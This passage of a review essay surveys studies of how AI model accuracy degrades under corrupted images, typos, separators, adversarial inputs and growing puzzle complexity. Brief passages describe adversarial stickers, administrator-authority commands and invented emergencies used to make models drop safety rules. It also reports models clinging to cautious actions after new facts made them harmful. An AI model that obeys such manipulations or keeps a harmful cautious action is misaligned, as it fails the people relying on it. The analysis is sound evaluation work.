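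The curves in *LAION-C* can't show whether accuracy naturally declines gradually, however, because Li and colleagues chose the corruption levels to make the decline gradual. They set the top level so that either people or a reference model could only guess, and spaced the others to produce a steady fall. If a classifier's accuracy collapses between 3% and 4% blur, five levels placed inside that interval will produce a gentle slope. Such a scale is good for comparing models, but the shape of the curve depends partly on the spacing.

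### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models take a picture and a written question and reply in text. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) tested 27 open models and six proprietary ones. The proprietary models included GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were current in late 2026 and ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting.

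Kim and Moon also chose most of their severity levels so that accuracy would fall in roughly even steps. Their blur doubled at each level, from 0.4% to 6.4% of the picture's shorter side. Because the blur doubles, even steps in accuracy mean that accuracy falls fastest at low levels of blur when plotted on a linear axis.

Kim and Moon tested resolution differently, by repeatedly halving the picture's width and height down to 1/32 of the original. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 started about 20 points above the open models and fell to the same level. Every model has to guess once a picture has lost the necessary detail, so the better models lost more accuracy because they started higher, not because they are more brittle. The scoring may also exaggerate the drop at the smallest sizes, because Kim and Moon marked an answer wrong if the picture was too small for the model to accept.

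On counting, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost far less accuracy than the open models as the number of objects rose from at most three to between 21 and 50. The pictures still contained the information needed to count the objects, so a more capable model could use it. This is evidence that the boundary of competence has moved outwards, at least for counting.

People are poor at predicting which image corruptions will lower a model's score. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open vision-language models on pictures altered with 133 combinations of corruption and severity. Averaged over nine of the models, severe darkening lowered scores on one benchmark by 1.6 percentage points, while a mild blur like that of frosted glass lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions did at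 their highest severity. The worst corruption, an artefact of resizing, lowered one model's score by 34 points, though most mild corruptions lowered scores by a point or less.

AI systems can therefore tolerate much larger changes of some kinds than of others. A single curve of accuracy against severity, averaged over many corruptions, would mix harmless changes with very harmful ones. Saxena and colleagues used only three levels for each graded corruption, which is too few to distinguish a steep decline in accuracy from a sudden drop.

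A smooth decline in average accuracy can also hide a split between questions that are hardly affected by the corruption and others on which the model fails suddenly. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models had to say whether an object was present in increasingly blurred pictures. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, not far above guessing. But many answers stayed the same at every level of blur, and 93.3% of those were correct. The models evidently didn't need the lost detail for these questions, and could have relied on rough shapes or on what such scenes usually contain. In the tests by Saxena and colleagues, one model answered 42% of questions correctly with no picture.

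*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) found that the performance of four open models fell gradually under moderate blur and collapsed under heavy blur. When the researchers combined blur with misleading documents, every model lost more accuracy than the sum of the separate losses. A system can therefore be well within its limits for each stress alone and still fail when both occur, in which case testing each stress separately overestimates what the system can handle. The models were also poorly calibrated under stress.

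### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

Distribution shift often can't be graded by severity, as when a hospital buys a different scanner or a wildlife camera moves to another forest. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examined whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy after such a change, testing more than 3,000 models that ranged from simple statistical methods to large neural networks.

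For many shifts, models' accuracy on familiar data almost perfectly predicted their accuracy on shifted data. The researchers plotted each model as a point, with familiar accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other. Both axes used a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range so that a rise from 84% to 98% takes up about as much room as a rise from 50% to 84%. On a new test set built to resemble an older collection of small photographs, a straight line explained 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models. For added fog, it explained 99%. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line.

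Each model contributes a single point to this line, so unlike a performance curve, the line can't show whether a model would decline gradually or abruptly if the shift grew. But if a new model scores higher on familiar data, its score on the shifted data will probably be higher by a predictable amount.

The exceptions matter for safety. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals and tested them on samples from another hospital, which had different staining and imaging. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one, so the familiar score alone couldn't show which models would do badly there. Adding random noise to small photographs also broke the usual link between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

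Results for vision-language models are less orderly. *BRUCE* (2026), a test of scientific questions with increasingly corrupted images, found that good performance on clean images does not always carry over to corrupted ones. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated. These results may not contradict the earlier line, because "robustness" often means how much accuracy declines, and the ImageNet-C results show that accuracy under corruption can improve from one network to the next while the decline stays the same.

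### Adversarial examples and "robust yet fragile"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model fail. Even an almost invisible alteration can change a confident answer. Some alterations are easier to see, such as the stickers that made a vision system classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish this from ordinary corruption by what each test measures. A corruption test takes the average accuracy over changes that occur without regard to the model. An adversarial test looks for the worst change within a small budget:

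corruption robustness = average accuracy over corruptions c

adversarial robustness = lowest accuracy over all changes δ with size below b

A simple classifier shows how one model can do well on the first and badly on the second. Suppose it multiplies each of d pixel values by a weight, adds the results and chooses between two categories by the sign of the total. Let m be the length of the smallest change that would flip its answer for a particular picture. An attacker who knows the weights can make exactly that change. The answer stays right if a change in that direction is shorter than m and becomes wrong if it is longer.

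Random noise of length L mostly points in directions that don't affect the total. Only about L ÷ √d of it typically lies along the direction that matters, and half the time it pushes the total the safe way. The chance of a flip is approximately

Φ(−m√d ÷ L)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 pixel values, so √d is about 388. Noise 194 times as long as the attacker's change flips the answer about 2% of the time. At 388 times the length this rises to 16%, and at 776 times to 31%. The same classifier on the same picture therefore declines gradually under random noise and fails in a single step along the chosen direction.

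Real networks are more complicated, but the geometry carries over in part. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a proof that, for some simple datasets, any classifier that makes errors can be fooled by adversarial changes whose size shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. When d is large, even a rare region of error lies close to almost every correctly classified input, so a low average error rate does not protect against someone who can search for that region.

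Average accuracy can appear to fall smoothly as an attack gets larger, because the model's answer flips at a different attack size for each picture. A user relying on the answer for a single picture would still see it change abruptly.

The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle called systems "robust yet fragile" if they withstand the disturbances they were optimised for but are very sensitive to others. In one of their models, a forest manager cuts firebreaks where sparks usually land. Common fires stay small, but a spark in an unexpected place can start a very large fire. Training has a similar effect on classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich report earlier findings that training a network on one kind of blur did not make it reliable on other kinds, and that training on several kinds could slightly lower its performance.

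The forest comparison fits adversarial examples less well. The forest is fragile because it is protected against common fires, whereas the simple classifier above is fragile because of the number of dimensions and gains no protection in return. Robustness to noise and robustness to attacks also don't have to trade off. One training method designed to resist attacks failed against stronger ones that researchers devised later, but it still made a classifier's answers considerably more stable under ordinary noise, blur and weather.

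Small natural changes to an input can also change a model's answer, even without an attacker. When Hendrycks and Dietterich gradually resized a picture, the network ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. This is brittleness in the second sense, where a system fails on some inputs within the range it usually handles. Language models have similar failures.

### Typos, padding and separators in text

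*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered exam-style questions in ways that should leave the answer unchanged, such as adding typos, splitting and merging words, surrounding questions with extra characters, and paraphrasing. A language model checked 2,400 of the riskiest alterations and found only five that had damaged information needed for the answer.

Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, typos lowered GPT-5's average score by 9.3 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 4.3. Extra spaces between characters lowered Claude's score more, by 6.5 points. Newer models have since replaced both, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better at its usual settings. But in a separate test with the most harmful changes, writing out its reasoning only reduced Claude's average loss from 2.8 points to 2.4.

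Padding had little effect on GPT-5's average score. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the question lowered it by 0.77 points, and adding five spaces raised it slightly. The same quotation marks lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by 21.6 points. The effect on GPT-5 varied, however. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks to estimate the uncertainty, the interval for GPT-5's loss from padding ran from 0 to 10.9 points.

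Most of these results compare clean text with text damaged at a single level, so they can't show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly as damage increases. The level of typos was also high, since each word had a 50% chance of receiving some. In a smaller experiment, Romanou and colleagues increased the number of alterations step by step for two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B. Accuracy declined fairly steadily as typos increased. Added spaces and blank lines had little effect, while quotation marks caused sharper drops when many were added. These results are averages over several benchmarks, so they could hide sudden drops on particular kinds of question.

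Changing words in the prompts made code generation fail almost completely. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Qwen-32B's success rate fell from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models failed mostly because they copied the altered words into their programs. A program containing "numbe r" instead of "number", for example, would not run. Romanou and colleagues did not report this test for GPT-5 or Claude.

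Because scoring is all-or-nothing, this habit makes scores collapse. By default, word splitting alters each word with a probability of 30%. If a model copies ten words into its program, the chance that all ten are intact is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The models may have fully understood the task. On school maths problems, where a copied misspelling doesn't make the answer wrong, word changes lowered Qwen-32B's score by 15 points and Llama's by only 3. An agent that ran its program, read the error message and tried again might avoid much of the collapse.

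Padding lowered Qwen-32B's score on the maths problems from 65% to 20%, so copying can't explain everything. Combined changes also lowered accuracy more than single changes, as they did for pictures. Some pairs of changes reduced a smaller Qwen model's accuracy by up to about 45%, and the order of the changes affected the result. Wording can affect agents' performance more than faults in their tools do, according to Rabanser and colleagues.

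Even changing a single character in a prompt can affect a model's score. People often put a few solved examples in a prompt before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character separating these examples, trying 30 symbols such as commas and hash signs. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the gap between the best and worst symbol was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", a gap of 45.6 points. Newer models have superseded all four.

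The separators have no natural order from mild to severe, so this experiment can't show whether performance declines gradually or abruptly. It does show how far performance can fall on a single separator. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the symbols, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Most symbols therefore worked reasonably well, and a tester who tried only a few could easily have missed the question mark. Telling Qwen which separator to expect improved its score by 14.2 points, but a larger Llama model was no less sensitive to the separator than the small one.

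### New facts that change the right answer

A model can also fail by changing its answer too little. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of scenarios that differed by one added fact. A cautious action was right in the first scenario, but the added fact made it harmful in the second. For example, waiting before stopping a computer process is normally prudent, but not if the process is encrypting a company's files for ransom.

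Models kept their old answer after the new fact in an average of 32.4% of the safety scenarios they had answered correctly at first, compared with 15.1% of everyday commonsense questions. Every model had a higher rate on safety questions, though the gap varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the old answer in 43.8% of safety cases and 15.5% of commonsense ones, GPT-5.4 in 22.8% and 10.7%, and Qwen3-32B in 16.2% and 15.4%.

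The first set of scores did not reveal this. In scenarios about sharing scarce resources, all 12 models chose correctly more than 90% of the time before the new fact was introduced. Afterwards, the share of old answers each model kept ranged from 13.7% to 90%. This resembles what Woods and Branlat call getting stuck in outdated approaches.

Lack of understanding doesn't seem to be the main cause. Choi and Kwon took 320 cases where a model had kept the old action and asked three models to predict the consequences of that action. The predictions correctly included the harm in 84.7% of cases. Distrust of the new fact explains some of the failures. Telling seven models that the update was unverified raised the rate at which they kept the old answer from 25% to 44.4%. This caution may be sensible, because an attacker could invent an emergency to get a model to drop a safety rule. But telling the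 models that the update was verified only lowered the rate from 25% to 22.5%.

Each scenario had only two versions, so the experiment does not test how fast performance declines. A graded experiment could vary the strength of the evidence for the new fact to find where a model changes its answer. An abrupt change would not necessarily be a fault, because at some point the other action becomes the better one.

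### A severity ladder and its apparent cliff

Golsefid altered maths problems at five levels, putting several kinds of textual stress on one scale. Four models, all since superseded, answered the 4,473 versions that passed automatic checks. Between the unaltered problems and level 5, accuracy fell from 98% to 65% for o4-mini, the strongest model. It fell from 94% to 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 89% to 41% for GPT-4o mini and from 72% to 41% for Phi-4 mini. Most of the loss came at level 5, so the pooled curves appear to drop sharply there.

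The collapse points for the separate kinds of change look quite different. The table gives the level of each, using the 80% threshold.

| Kind of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Spelling and word errors | none | none | none | 2 |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | 1 | none |
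| Longer context | none | none | 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The levels of unanswerable questions represent different kinds of flaw rather than a scale of severity. Level 1 leaves out necessary information, level 2 cites invented evidence, and level 5 rests on an impossible premise. The correct response is to point out the problem. The models did so for 92% to 95% of the questions with missing information, but three of the four did so for only 7% or 8% of those with impossible premises, doing the arithmetic instead. Phi-4 mini, the weakest at ordinary maths, pointed out 47% of the impossible premises.

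Golsefid attributes the cliff to these impossible premises, and a rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Suppose that o4-mini answers 7% of them correctly and 98% of everything else at level 5. To bring its overall accuracy down to 65%, impossible premises would have to make up a share s of the level, where

0.98(1 − s) + 0.07s = 0.65

This gives s = 36%, but unanswerable questions of all five types make up only 9% of the whole test. Either level 5 contains unusually few questions of other kinds, or something else fails there too.

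Conflicting instructions also bring o4-mini to its collapse point, at level 5. It has no collapse point for the other five kinds of change, which preserve the answer, so the apparent cliff comes from two kinds of question. Paraphrases, spelling errors and formatting hardly reduced o4-mini's performance, so the test never reached the edge of the model's competence on them and can't show what happens there.

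The conflicting instructions are the better candidate for a real cliff. They range from a mild suggestion to use another method (level 1) to a command that claims an administrator's authority (level 5). o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above the threshold through level 4 and fell below it at level 5. But the levels also differ in their kind of wording, and a model that obeys the level 5 command may be treating it as a genuine instruction from the user. An experimenter could test whether the drop is abrupt by keeping the type of command fixed and varying one feature in small steps, such as how many times the command appears.

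## Performance as problems become more complex

A problem can become harder while its wording stays just as clear. Puzzles are convenient for studying this because an experimenter can add a piece without changing the rules, and a short program can check every move in the answer.

### The case for abrupt collapse

The best-known evidence that reasoning models suddenly collapse comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which Apple researchers tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size.

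| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too | 11 for three pairs |
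| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks into a given order | roughly proportional to n |

Most of the experiments compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without extended reasoning. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Each model made about 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. An attempt counted as a failure if it included even one illegal move.

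The results fell into three regimes. On small puzzles, the models without extended reasoning matched or outperformed the reasoning models while writing less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both types. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

The models seem to have reached a limit of ability rather than run out of tokens. They mostly stopped well short of the token limit, and near the collapse they wrote less reasoning as the puzzles grew. They still collapsed at about the same sizes when Shojaee and colleagues put a solution algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, although following instructions should be easier than finding a solution. The number of moves explained only part of the difficulty. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi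 puzzles that needed around 100 moves, yet failed River Crossing puzzles that needed 11.

### Objections and replies

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argues that the models ran out of room to write out their solutions rather than failing to reason. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks takes 82,000, which exceeds the output limit. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before this point, and suggests that they cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

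Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually comes early, around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. This answers Lawsen well, because a list that a model had cut short on purpose would be incomplete but contain no wrong moves. The revised version of the paper also leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the same objection directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, then gave it the resulting position and asked for the next few. It made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks and still failed consistently at about eight disks and above. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse: they began to struggle at four disks, often repeating cycles of legal moves without reaching the goal.

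Output length therefore can't be the main cause of the failures. But the model still had to get all 255 moves right across the separate requests, so the test doesn't distinguish a sudden loss of ability from a low, steady error rate. Ten attempts is also a small sample, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail all ten in about one test out of 18.

The objection to River Crossing was more damaging. Shojaee and colleagues originally included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, which have no solution, and marked the models wrong for not solving them. They later removed these cases and pointed out that the models mostly collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

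Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable cases, and it reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. This case is easy despite its size. With four seats, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so every actor travels with the right agent and no trip risks breaking the safety rule. The solution takes 197 trips, but they repeat the same two steps. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-seat boat, which have few valid solutions. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of complexity, and performance plotted against it could fall and then rise again.

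Lawsen also objected to the Blocks World prompt, which asked for the shortest solution although the checking program accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding a valid one, so models that followed the instruction may have put effort into a requirement that was not scored.

In the last test, Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks instead of listing the moves themselves. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

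Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably common in training data, and that they wanted to measure whether a model can carry out the steps itself. Their finding that a supplied algorithm doesn't help fits Lawsen's result. The models had the procedure but couldn't follow it reliably in text for hundreds of moves. An agent that can run code therefore has a far wider competence envelope on this puzzle than the same model without tools. An agent that switched to code on its own when the puzzle got too long would come close to graceful extensibility, but Lawsen prompted the model to write code.

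### Whether small errors add up to a collapse

Rare mistakes at a constant rate could also produce a collapse. For Tower of Hanoi with N disks, the pⁿ formula for all-or-nothing scoring becomes

success rate = p^(2^N − 1)

The table shows this for two values of p. The lower one, 99.33%, gives DeepSeek-R1's reported success rate of 18.2% at eight disks.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99.33% per move |
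|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 94% | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | almost 0% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi slightly more than doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the model's success rate. Squaring barely changes a rate near 100% but sharply reduces a lower one: 97% becomes 94%, while 18% becomes 3%. A plot of success rate against the number of disks therefore shows a plateau and then a steep fall, even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same. Plotted against the number of moves, the same results show a smooth exponential decline.

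DeepSeek-R1's last two results fit this account. Shojaee and colleagues report that it collapsed at nine disks, where the constant rate predicts 3.3% success. A model with that true success rate would fail all 25 attempts about 43% of the time, so the collapse could have occurred without any special change between eight and nine disks. The fit is rough, however, because the 18.2% success rate at eight disks has a standard error of about 8 points.

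Early first errors are also consistent with this account. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of moves, its first mistake comes after about 100 moves on average, whether the solution has 1,023 moves or 4,095. This matches what Shojaee and colleagues found with ten disks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are harder to explain with a single error rate. It solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but with a 1% chance of error per move it would succeed only 73% of the time. Succeeding 95% of the time at five disks requires an error rate below 0.2%. With eight disks, a typical first error around move 45 implies a rate of about 2%. If both figures hold for Claude, its error rate rose at least tenfold between five and eight disks.

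The rate doesn't keep rising steadily after that. Claude got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Individual attempts would vary this much by chance, but averages over 25 attempts probably wouldn't. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models' first errors were more spread out than those of non-reasoning models, as one would expect from a mixture of careful and careless attempts.

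Claude's error rate therefore probably did change, but it is unclear whether it jumped at one size or climbed over several. As Dellibarda Varela and colleagues note, the paper does not give exact success rates for each setting. A better test would record the first error in each of several hundred attempts at each size, then compare the error rate across sizes over, say, the first 30 moves. If errors merely accumulate, this rate should be the same for five disks as for ten.

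The shorter puzzles give clearer evidence against error accumulation. With a 1% chance of error per move, a model should solve an 11-move River Crossing puzzle 90% of the time, but the models often broke a rule by the fourth move. They seem to have had trouble with the rules themselves. In one published example with only two pairs, Claude rejected several legal moves as unsafe, then overlooked a real violation in the solution it chose.

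Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out accumulated random errors by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token. Its accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. But the puzzle has only one starting position for each number of disks, so a model that always makes the same choices repeats the same attempt. Its success rate at each size can only be close to 0% or 100%, which guarantees a sudden drop. In Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 solved the four-block puzzle in 44.1% of attempts with random choices and in none when it always chose the most likely token.

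In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They report that accuracy dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, beyond a threshold that differed between puzzles. But they define the threshold as the level where accuracy falls fastest, and almost any declining curve has such a level, even a smooth one.

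We can't tell from the shape of the performance curve alone how a model solves the puzzle. Utsho and colleagues also argue that a model with genuine algorithmic reasoning should decline gradually, and that a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. But in the table above, a model that applies the correct algorithm and makes a mistake on one move in a thousand drops from 88% success to 2% when five disks are added.

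### The accuracy law

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, turned the idea of accumulating errors into a general law for an ideal reasoning model:

accuracy = exp(−λκ)

Here κ is the smallest number of basic steps that solves the problem, and λ is a decay rate that depends on the model. The logarithm of accuracy then falls in proportion to complexity. If the first 100 steps reduce a model's accuracy by 10%, the next 100 reduce it by 10% of what remains. This proportional decline is the same at every level of complexity, so the law rules out a sudden drop at any particular level.

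Nobody can calculate κ for most problems, so Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested two consequences of the law on 11 models. One is that accuracy should fall as problems need more steps. They wrote 30 versions of each of 40 questions, with version N applying the same operation N times. The rank correlation between N and the logarithm of accuracy ranged from −0.87 to −0.98, where −1 would mean that accuracy fell with every increase in N.

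This supports the law's prediction that accuracy falls, but not that it falls exponentially, because a rank correlation ignores the size of each fall. A model whose accuracy slipped from 95% to 90% over 15 versions and then dropped to 5% could get the same correlation as one whose accuracy declined exponentially.

The law also implies that accuracies on unrelated questions multiply, so a model that solves one question 80% of the time and another 70% of the time should solve both together 56% of the time. None of the 11 models came close to this pattern. On average, the logarithm of accuracy differed from the prediction by between 0.49 and 2.4 times the prediction's typical size.

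Some of this mismatch may be noise. The models made only eight attempts at each question, and the predicted values are small when most questions are easy, so a few odd results can produce a large relative error. Still, the law is better treated as a baseline than as an established fact. It describes what would happen if errors only accumulated, and a model whose performance falls much faster must also be failing in some other way.

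### Logical phase transitions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite in *Logical Phase Transitions*. They claim that accuracy on logic problems stays stable over a range of complexity and then collapses at critical points, much as ice melts at a particular temperature. In each problem, the model must use some premises to decide whether a statement is true, false or uncertain, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

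They scored the complexity of each problem by its logical structure:

complexity = √(weighted count of logical operators + 2 × number of reasoning steps)

"And" and "or" have a weight of 1, "not", "all" and "some" have a weight of 2, "if … then" has a weight of 3, and "either … or, but not both" has a weight of 3.5. The researchers chose weights that made the score correlate well with accuracy on a separate set of problems. Of the formulas they compared, the square root correlated most strongly, at −0.40. That accounts for about 16% of the variation between problems, so two problems with the same score can differ a great deal in difficulty.

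The tests covered 16 models, from the one-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.1. None is a current leading model. In one table, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model prompted to reason step by step, scored 75.5% on low-complexity problems, 58.4% on medium and 39.4% on high. The score fell by 17 points and then by 19, which looks gradual.

A sudden drop could go unnoticed with only three levels of complexity, but the paper also gives results for nine. Most drops between neighbouring levels are under 20 percentage points. The largest is 24.6 points, for Qwen3-14B, which falls from 70.1% to 45.5%.

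The square root also helps to create the appearance of a plateau. Going from a score of 1 to 2 adds 3 to the weighted total inside the root, while going from 8 to 9 adds 17. If accuracy declined exponentially with this total, as the accuracy law suggests, it would fall slowly at first on the square-root axis and then faster. Allowing for guesses, the curve would be

accuracy = 1/3 + 2/3 × exp(−total ÷ c)

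where c sets how quickly accuracy declines. The table compares this curve, with c = 40 to match DeepSeek V3.1, with two models' results. It assumes that the nine levels are centred on scores of 1 to 9.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve | 98% | 94% | 87% | 78% | 69% | 60% | 53% | 47% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95% | 86% | 87% | 78% | 72% | 60% | 48% | 47% | 47% |
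| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 95% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 70% | 46% | 32% | 34% |

The smooth curve stays within 8 points of DeepSeek V3.1's scores at every level, so it can explain that model's results without a phase transition. A smooth curve that passes through 79% at level 5 would still be at 59% at level 8, but Qwen3-14B had fallen to chance by then. Some models may therefore have a real threshold on these problems, but the evidence doesn't support the claim in *Logical Phase Transitions* that every model has one.

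### Problems with a threshold of their own

Some kinds of problem become much harder near a particular point, whoever is solving them. Random logic puzzles, for example, are hardest at a certain ratio of constraints to variables. A sudden fall in accuracy near such a point may be due more to the problem than to the model.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, gave models a list of equations between variables, such as a = b and b = c, and asked whether two of the variables must be equal. Each possible equation had the same probability of appearing in the list. With few equations, the variables form many small groups. When the probability reaches about 1/n for n variables, a large group begins to form, connected by long chains of equations. Above about ln n ÷ (n − 1), nearly all the variables belong to one group and the chains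 get shorter. For 144 variables, these probabilities give lists of about 72 and 358 equations.

Errors peaked in this region, but at different places for different models. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning did worst near the upper point, where almost everything becomes connected, while DeepSeek-R1 did worst nearer the lower point, where the chains are longest. More equations can therefore make the task easier for a reasoning model, so anyone who assumes that a longer list is always harder would misread the curve.

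The clearest sudden drop in accuracy in any of these studies came as the chain of equations grew longer. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning was wrong 4.4% of the time when one equation directly linked the two variables, 58% when the chain had two equations, and 85% when it had three. If each equation had simply added a separate 4.4% chance of error, the error rate for two equations would have been about 9%. An 85% error rate on a yes-or-no question also suggests that the model wasn't guessing at random. It may have answered "no" whenever the list didn't state the equality directly.

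DeepSeek-R1 made errors far less often, but its error rate also grew faster than the number of equations in the chain. The rate rose from 0.04% with three equations to 0.78% with seven, whereas a constant error rate per equation would have given about 0.09%. Chain length may not be the only cause, since long chains occur mostly in lists of a particular density. DeepSeek-R1 also made more errors when it answered ten questions about a list in the same conversation than when it answered only one.

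Newer reasoning models suppressed most of the errors. The table shows each model's error rate with 144 variables under the conditions it found hardest.

| Model | Type | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and V3.2 | without reasoning | over 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | without reasoning | about 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | reasoning | about 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | reasoning | about 1% |
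| GPT-5-mini | reasoning | about 1% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 appears in both groups, so most of its improvement must come from writing out its reasoning. But Gemini 3 Flash avoided much of the collapse without doing so.

### Moving the boundary and changing the curve

These results show that the boundary can move outwards a long way. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning handles lists of equations on which it fails almost completely without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with River Crossing for three pairs and a two-seat boat, where the models in the Apple study mostly failed. The counting results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Kim and Moon's 2026 tests are further evidence of this. But if a model's error rate is about 1% throughout a test, the test no longer reaches the model's boundary and can't show how the model fails there.

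In Tower of Hanoi, a model can improve greatly and stay just as brittle. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model succeeds half the time at about 9.4 disks. At 99.99%, with a tenth as many errors, it succeeds half the time at about 12.8. In both cases, success falls from 90% to 10% over about four and a half disks. The success curve moves 3.3 disks to the right without changing shape. A checking program that caught nine out of ten errors and let the model retry would have the same effect.

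The Gemma 3 models in *Logical Phase Transitions* follow this pattern fairly well. Accuracy first drops below 60% at level 4 for the model with 4 billion weights, and at level 6 for those with 12 and 27 billion. The largest fall between neighbouring levels is about 19 or 20 percentage points for all three, so the larger models decline about as steeply as the smallest.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether training has raised a model's accuracy or moved its threshold. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems of gradually increasing complexity and concluded that this raised its accuracy without moving the threshold. Its score on medium problems rose from 58.4% to 64.2%. But the untrained model lost 19 points between medium and high complexity, so on that slope a gain of 5.8 points is equivalent to shifting the curve by about a third of a level. The two descriptions differ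 only if the curve has a clear plateau or a sharp drop.

Writing a program changes how performance varies with complexity. The code that solves Tower of Hanoi for seven disks also solves it for 15, so success no longer depends on the number of disks until the computer runs out of time or memory. The remaining risk is that the program is wrong. If it fails at every size, one small puzzle is enough to expose the fault, but some faults appear only on large puzzles.

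## Performance as tasks become longer

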